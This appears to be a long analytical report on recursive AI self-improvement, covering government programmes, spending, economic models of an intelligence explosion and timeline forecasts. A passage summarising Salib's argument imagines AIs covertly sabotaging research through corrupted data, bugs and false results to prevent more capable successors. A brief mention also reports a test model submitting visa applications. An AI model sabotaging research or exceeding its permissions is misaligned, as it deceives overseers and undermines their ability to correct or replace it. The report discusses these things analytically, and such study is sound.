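The Genesis Mission, the largest public programme with a stated interest in self-improving models, is formally civilian. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains US nuclear weapons, has built most of it. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a student essay in favour of a national AI effort, notes that the order called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

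The order itself committed no money, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out. Funding followed in stages, some of it from a law Congress had passed before the order. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced a first $320 million in December. By July 2026 the total had passed $5 billion across more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

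The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, received $30 million of the December money, according to the Department of Energy. It is meant to "build and deploy self-improving AI models" for science, engineering and energy. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory leads the work. Department of Energy slides (2026) list a "Self-Improving Models Harness" among ModCon's deliverables. One ModCon team is using AI to adapt and optimise scientific software, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*.

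The December announcement doesn't say what "self-improving" means. The term could refer to a model that retrains on the results of each experiment, which would be useful in a laboratory but wouldn't make the model better at AI research. ModCon would come closer to recursive self-improvement if its models improved the methods used to train their successors, but nothing the department has announced shows this happening.

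Genesis trains mostly specialised models. The White House's plans include models for finding early signs of disease in veterans' health records and others for studying rare childhood cancers. The Pentagon and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons will use AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components. In July the government also chose 278 research projects. The largest, according to the Department of Energy, will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear power plants faster to build and cheaper to run.

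The mission depends on companies for general-purpose models. Its partners have promised more than $800 million in support, which the Department of Energy (2026) says includes computing credits, cloud services and access to foundation models, the large general models that other applications build on. The national laboratories are also expanding their computing through partnerships with companies, according to slides from March (Department of Energy, 2026).

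These partnerships could let the Department of Energy test self-improvement methods on much larger models than a university can. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that Argonne would get a machine called Equinox with 10,000 of its Blackwell chips, followed by one called Solstice with 100,000. The training run estimated earlier for a 27-billion-weight model, at 139,000 chip-hours, would take Equinox about 14 hours if it could use every chip efficiently. But the department would have to take the machine away from other work, and it would need people who know how to train such models.

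A government could decide to join self-modifying systems to language models. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) argues that national security and industrial competitiveness, rather than scientists, set the Genesis mission's priorities. If those priorities changed, the chips, data and laboratories would already be in place. But the Hamiltonian Journal's essay argues that Genesis is inadequate for building general AI because it has no way to coordinate the companies. It proposes a national consortium that would have a private-sector majority on its board and would not be allowed to develop general AI products of its own.

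### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a committee, although its name suggests a state programme. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not explain what powers it would have. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

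The charter the force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, with one part on "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

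*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force is concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. None of its announced tasks involves training a model, and no budget for this has appeared. But its members have considerable powers in their own offices, and the government could learn much more about what the companies' agents can do from an incident-reporting system.

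### China's doctrine and China's systems

Chinese military writers expect AI to transform war. The government's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and its 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. These documents show what the leadership wants, but they don't describe working systems that improve themselves.

The publicly known military systems are more ordinary. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, from an early version of Meta's Llama and trained it further on military conversations. In October 2025 Reuters found that about a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. Neither report describes a system that rewrites its own code or weights.

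This evidence suggests that the Chinese armed forces, like the American ones, build on companies' models. When a model's weights are open, they can easily do this without telling anyone.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed civilian institute founded in 2020, aims to build agents that learn from little data and set themselves tasks. Its best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child that lives in a virtual home. The institute's approach differs from that of the companies that train large language models, so its work could matter if a different learning method proved better. Tong Tong has not shown the kind of research ability that Claude and OpenAI's agents have.

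Government money also reaches Chinese start-ups such as Chaoyan Intelligence. The Hamiltonian Journal's essay mentions a much larger national investment fund of 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, to be spent over twenty years, an average of about $7 billion a year. Chinese officials have said the fund will also cover other technologies, such as quantum computing, so AI will receive only part of it.

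### Defence money in private laboratories

Military and intelligence agencies have paid for some of the self-improvement research described earlier. The US Army and Air Force helped fund SEAL, the system that writes its own training text. In November 2025 TechCrunch reported that Sakana AI had raised $135 million from investors including In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

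In-Q-Tel usually invests small sums to give intelligence agencies an early look at new technology and encourage companies to adapt it to the agencies' needs. Its investment in Sakana shows that American intelligence agencies had reason to follow one of the best-known groups in the field, but it doesn't make Sakana's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which opened seven months later, an intelligence project. The other investors included banks and venture capital firms, and Sakana says it will publish its work openly.

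Such links are common in AI research and are weak evidence of secret control. A grant for a university paper that anyone can read gives the funder little advantage over other readers. A contract that kept the results secret, or let an agency run the system on classified data, would matter more.

### Money and computing power

State programmes and companies now spend on very different scales.

| Programme or organisation | Amount | Purpose |
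|---|---|---|
| MATHBAC, Phase I | Up to $2 million per award | Mathematics of agent communication |
| ModCon | $30 million | Self-improving models for science |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Over $650 million raised by May 2026 | Automated AI research |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion by July 2026 | AI for science in more than 15 agencies |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to about $740 billion planned for 2026 | All capital spending, mostly data centres and chips |

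Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune (October 2026). At that rate, the four companies together would spend as much as the whole Genesis commitment in about two and a half days. Most of the spending is for serving customers, not for self-improvement research, but the companies own the data centres and can shift capacity towards research if they expect it to be profitable.

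DARPA's budget is $4 billion to $5 billion a year. In 2018 the agency promised more than $2 billion for AI over several years, and according to the Hamiltonian Journal's essay, about 70% of DARPA's programmes now involve AI, machine learning or autonomy. That share would include both a robot vehicle and a theory of learning, so it is a poor guide to how much DARPA spends on models that improve themselves. Even if DARPA spent its whole budget on AI, that would be less than 1% of what the four companies planned to spend.

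Ownership of AI chips has shifted in the same direction. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The rest belonged mostly to governments and universities. The researchers estimated that their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the exact split is uncertain. The count would leave out secret machines, but also many that companies own.

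The gap matters most for training large models, since any agency could afford a scaffold that rewrites itself.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military has dealt with this gap by buying from the companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that Maven, a system by the software company Palantir that helped the US military strike targets in Iran, was reportedly running Claude during the strikes.

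The arrangement with Anthropic broke down over who decides how a model may be used. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This can keep a supplier out of defence work, including work for other contractors.

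In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The vote was two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

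The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument has some force for a military that relies on somebody else's system. Anthropic plans to weaken Claude Fable 5 for some self-improvement work, so an army that built a self-rewriting agent around such a model couldn't be sure that the supplier would leave the model unchanged.

The dispute also shows the limits of coercion. The government can exclude a company from contracts and put pressure on its other customers, but the designation did not give the Pentagon Claude's weights, the researchers who train it or a replacement of its own. By June the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos. If the Pentagon wanted a model free of any supplier's influence, it could require a company to hand over a copy of its weights, train its own model, or use an open-weight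 one. It could use an open-weight model immediately, but the best ones are some months behind the best closed models and come from China.

### What secrecy hides

The public record leaves out classified programmes, so an open programme like MATHBAC doesn't show what an intelligence agency might be doing. The US government also plans to keep secret some of what it learns about companies' models. Under the June executive order, the NSA will use classified tests to decide which models need scrutiny, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). The agency will share its findings with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", reports heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A developer may also ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify for scrutiny, so officials could learn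 of a strong system before the public does.

A state can hide a cheap hybrid much more easily than an expensive one. An agency could download an open model, put it in a self-rewriting scaffold and run it on a few hundred chips in an existing data centre, without any supplier seeing the traffic or any investor noticing the purchase. The agency might also use a company's model on a classified network. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that serves the nuclear weapons laboratories. Outsiders cannot know what tools and scaffolds the laboratories have added since.

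Software sometimes becomes public when someone detects it in use. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence group described experimental malware that called a language model to rewrite its own code, but did not attribute it to any government. Google linked Russian military intelligence to another program that called a language model during an attack, but that program used the model to generate commands and did not rewrite itself.

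Chinese military work is harder still to assess, because procurement notices and academic papers show only what the authorities allow people to publish. Outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese armed forces have a better self-modifying agent than ChatBIT's successors, or how well any such agent works. The same is true of classified American programmes. The spending figures make a secret frontier model unlikely in either country, but they don't rule out a secret scaffold that gets better results from a known model than anyone has reported.

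## When self-improvement would speed itself up

A lead would be worth far more to any of these builders if self-improvement sped itself up. That would happen only if each improvement sped up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Better AI could do the work of the extra researchers, but perhaps it wouldn't improve fast enough to keep up.

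### A formula for the feedback

Economists have a simple model of research that applies to this problem. Let S stand for software efficiency, so that when S doubles, a company needs half as much computing power for the same result. Let R stand for research effort, the amount of work that goes into better software. Then

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportion by which S grows in a year, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same.

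Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. The ratio equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

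The values in this table are illustrative. In each case β is 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes six months.

| λ | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If that continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept this but say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

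Progress could be fast even if r is below 1, because research effort could jump when AI first takes over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a day's worth of human work. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than present models.

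If research effort rose only a hundredfold and λ were 0.4, the first doubling would take about one month instead of six. Ten doublings would take 13 months, even though each took longer than the last. People who had to respond to the results might not notice that progress was slowing.

### Estimating r from past research

The case that r is probably above 1 comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. When software improves at a steady pace, the help from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of ideas. In that case

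r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson therefore needed two growth rates. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. The cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but part of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. The number of researchers in the field seemed to be growing more slowly than that, which puts r above 1.

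A different kind of AI might not improve as quickly as language models recently have, since other kinds of software have often improved much less. Forethought cites a study of a wide range of algorithms in which nearly half the families had gained almost no efficiency on large problems over several decades.

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields ran from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7, so the data for those fields fit either acceleration or decline.

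Chan and colleagues averaged the values for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This is much faster than the accelerating case in the table, and only part of the difference comes from the higher r. The pace of acceleration depends on λ − β, which is 0.39 here and 0.1 in the table, so two people who agree on r could still disagree about whether an acceleration would take months or years.

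The measurements behind all these figures are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that transformers took from computer vision. Including that wider effort might raise r, because university research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own. For software efficiency, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress.

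The formula may also fail when research effort grows very quickly. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply effort many times over. The formula sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so a sudden large increase in researchers produces almost instant progress. In practice, researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can plan the next.

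In Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Forethought went on to estimate the size of the acceleration. One reader objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. That objection to the precise forecasts is reasonable, but it doesn't undermine the weaker claim that nobody can rule out r above 1.

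### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

So far, R has grown in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run.

In a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 instead of counting papers. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled a year. They gave computing two thirds of the weight in research effort, roughly its share of research spending. Combined effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

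That value applies to a company that adds both chips and people. If it can add only AI researchers, doubling their number raises research effort by 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and r falls to a third. The earlier range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

This calculation assumes that labour can partly replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

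- If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run, and r = 1 remains the threshold.
- If σ equals 1, the threshold applies to the reduced value of r, as in the calculation above.
- If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

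One paper uses 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. It estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If a company responds to a 10% fall in the relative price of computing by using about 20% more computing per employee, σ is about 2. The paper's main estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace chips.

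In their second version, they measured experiments instead of raw computing. Companies often need to test an idea at close to the size of their largest model. Those models grew so fast that each test became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for the tests anyway. In this version σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

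The first result is less secure than it looks. Accounting for model size changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way.

The second result has weaker data behind it. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing went to experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training, which implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody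 outside the companies knows whether it did.

### Ways around the shortage

One way around the shortage might be to learn more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. For small experiments to sustain the acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at using them to predict the results of large ones. LM2LM's predictor, which handled only small models, still needed new results from real runs.

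Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. This helps if the experiments stay the same size. If the company instead uses the saved computing to train a more capable model on the same chips, a full-size test of that model takes as much computing as before. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed and conclude that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models.

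Past software gains may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for models as large as the leading ones but only 1.5-fold for small models. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If such gains need ever larger runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of useful improvements, and estimates of r from a period of rapid growth in computing would be too high. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to get larger, and with a fixed stock of chips they would have reason to look for different methods.

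Training time is another limit, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the table's accelerating case, the eleventh doubling would also take three months, and the next would have to happen faster than a company can now train one model. The company could shorten training runs as software became more efficient, or keep improving an existing model with further training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

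A company can also add chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The feedback through buying chips is slower because someone has to build the factories, data centres and power stations. It favours the frontier companies, which can raise the money, over a start-up or a secret programme that has to work with the chips it already has.

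### More copies or better researchers

Doubling software efficiency could let a company run twice as many copies of the same AI, or train a more capable one. The formula treats these as equivalent, but unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would contribute almost nothing to research, while a single AI with better ideas than any human researcher might contribute more than a million average human researchers would.

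*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the effects of greater AI efficiency from those of greater AI capability. In its model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency increases the amount of AI work each chip supplies, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that need people. Efficiency alone soon stops helping because the human tasks hold up the rest, so research keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over those tasks. The paper leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments, so its conditions for acceleration are incomplete.

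Better software may also fail to produce better researchers. Chen and colleagues mention a pattern called "scientific amnesia", in which automated research systems behave better from one project to the next but accumulate no knowledge about research methods. In such a system, S grows while R stays much the same.

Acceleration could also be limited to part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component until it reaches a limit or the other components hold progress back. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version can only double its speed. AlphaEvolve's saving came to only 1% because it left the rest of Gemini's training unchanged.

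The same paper distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The feedback requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore become extremely good at programming, mathematics and its own training while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. A military planner or a hospital might see little change even when the acceleration was obvious inside an AI company.

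### Where the feedback stood in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a gain in software efficiency makes models capable enough to raise research effort by at least the same proportion. They measure progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that METR used at Anthropic, to find out how close the frontier companies are to that point.

From past models, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also assume that returns to research are 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if a 4.5-point gain more than doubled research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by roughly 15%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more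 productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A twofold gain would mean about 4% per point, and a gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive.

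This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic keeps adding chips and people, and AI can make both more productive without making the acceleration self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues count acceleration as self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in either.

The 15% threshold could easily be wrong. It is based on an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but another estimate cited in the same paper is tenfold. With research inputs still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But inputs may now be growing faster, since the share of OpenAI's research computing used by its coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, and that would raise the threshold again. The gain per point is also probably rising, because a jump from one weak model to another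 hardly affects research, while recent models can do whole tasks.

The evidence therefore suggests that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026, but doesn't rule out its starting soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Better data would help more than another model. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI workers, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the breakdown. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, to test directly whether chips limit progress. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a 2026 newsletter article, argues that governments should start by demanding more data on how far the companies have automated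 their research.

### An AI that declines to improve itself

All these estimates assume that the AI researchers do the work. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions that assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI with goals of its own would have the same reason as people to avoid building a more capable AI, because the successor might want something else and be better at getting it.

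Salib argues that an AI can't reliably avoid this by giving its successor the same training target, because training often instils goals that only resemble the target. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they put it in a version with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. In Salib's example, a system rewarded for making paper clips learns to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same reward, learns to cast paper clips instead and takes the metal that the first system wants to bend. The first AI can't simply copy its real goals into its successor, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

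Making exact copies might not solve the problem. If each copy's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, the copies become competitors. Running the same AI on faster chips carries less risk, but if the AI had to build a chip factory, people would have plenty of time to notice.

Salib then considers the order in which three abilities appear: recognising this danger, improving AI, and making a successor share one's goals. He expects them in that order, because recognising the danger is the easiest and most people can already do it. An AI with roughly human abilities would therefore stop improving itself until it could make a successor share its goals. Salib predicts that progress would level off at about that level of ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

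The weak point in Salib's argument is that companies decide when to train the next model. Salib concedes that people could push AI past human ability themselves, or use systems with no awareness of their own goals to do the research. Frontier companies already work in much this way. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, yet later models have done a large share of the research that produces their successors.

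An AI that objected could still interfere. Salib suggests that several AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better ones, by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that mislead researchers. In the formula, this would lower R, the useful research effort, and the company might mistake the sabotage for ideas getting harder to find. If it discovered the cause, it could retrain the AI or use another model. The sabotage would then delay self-improvement only for as long as the AI could hide it.

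## Forecasts of when such systems will appear

By late 2026, several well-known forecasters expected AI to take over AI research as early as 2027. Others expected this years later or doubted the evidence for it. Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts date different events. Hybrids that improve on a narrow task already exist, so the forecasts concern later milestones: AI that does most research under supervision, AI that could build its successor alone, and AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

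### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI says it met its first target, an automated research intern by September 2026. Its next target is an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. According to the website The Gentle Light, chief executive Sam Altman described this as an internal goal that the company might miss.

A target is also weaker evidence than a forecast. A company may choose a date to focus its staff or attract investors, and can redirect chips and people to meet that date. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the first target. Outsiders could check the 2028 target more easily if OpenAI said in advance how long the automated researcher's projects must be and how often it must succeed.

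### Clark's 60%

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. The forecast is about what a system could do, so it could come true even at a company that kept people in charge. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

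Clark based the figure on a judgement of many public test results. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce a paper's results using the paper's code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI can improve a small open model through further training, is closer to the event Clark is forecasting. In April 2026 the best systems scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by versions that people at the leading companies had trained. The models in the test are far smaller than the ones an AI would have to build under Clark's forecast.

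Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, noting that it had produced nothing as striking as AlphaGo's 37th move in the ten years since that game. But like Anthropic, Clark argued that most progress doesn't require such ideas. Clark also saw early signs of creativity in mathematics, where researchers applied a Gemini model to about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. But a proof checker can confirm a proof at once, and no comparable tool exists for judging a choice of research direction.

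### AI 2027 as a forecast from 2025

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. In the scenario, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

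The scenario writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster gives some probability to many later years.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%. The scenario allowed about 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027. At 75% of the predicted pace, the same progress would take about 43 months, until late 2028.

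The group's dates have moved a lot. The Gentle Light reported a revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group expected the automation of AI research, a stronger milestone, in 2027. Revising in both directions is a good sign of honesty, but it also suggests that new evidence could move the dates by years again.

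### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's model has three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

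The model starts from effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

It then estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The original version took this from METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows what task length corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite length does. In August they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift, and assume that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at regular intervals:

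u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. For example, if engineers work 4 times as fast today and d is six months, they will work 7 times as fast in six months and 13 times as fast in a year. The forecaster extends the curve until it reaches the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide.

The model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. As AI takes over coding and gains research taste, software efficiency grows faster, so the next milestone comes sooner. Many of the quantities are uncertain, so the group runs the model with many values and gets a range of dates.

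METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept only the simulated histories that reached this speed in November 2026 and compared the results with those from simpler methods.

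| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only histories that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, extended at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

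All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The February date is the least reliable in the table. In the August version, even Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group concedes that its model was wrong and isn't sure why. The few simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up may have done so for the wrong reasons, in which case their later course is weak evidence of what will happen. The median also moved later when the group required the histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

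The methods are less independent than they appear in the table, because most rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, the lower end of METR's range, AI contributes a factor of only about 1.24, and much of the reason for the earlier dates disappears. But the method that gives mid-2028 leaves out any further acceleration from automation, so its date could be too late if the staff's reports are accurate.

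### Others who changed their minds

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Several people had moved their forecasts earlier after METR's assessment.

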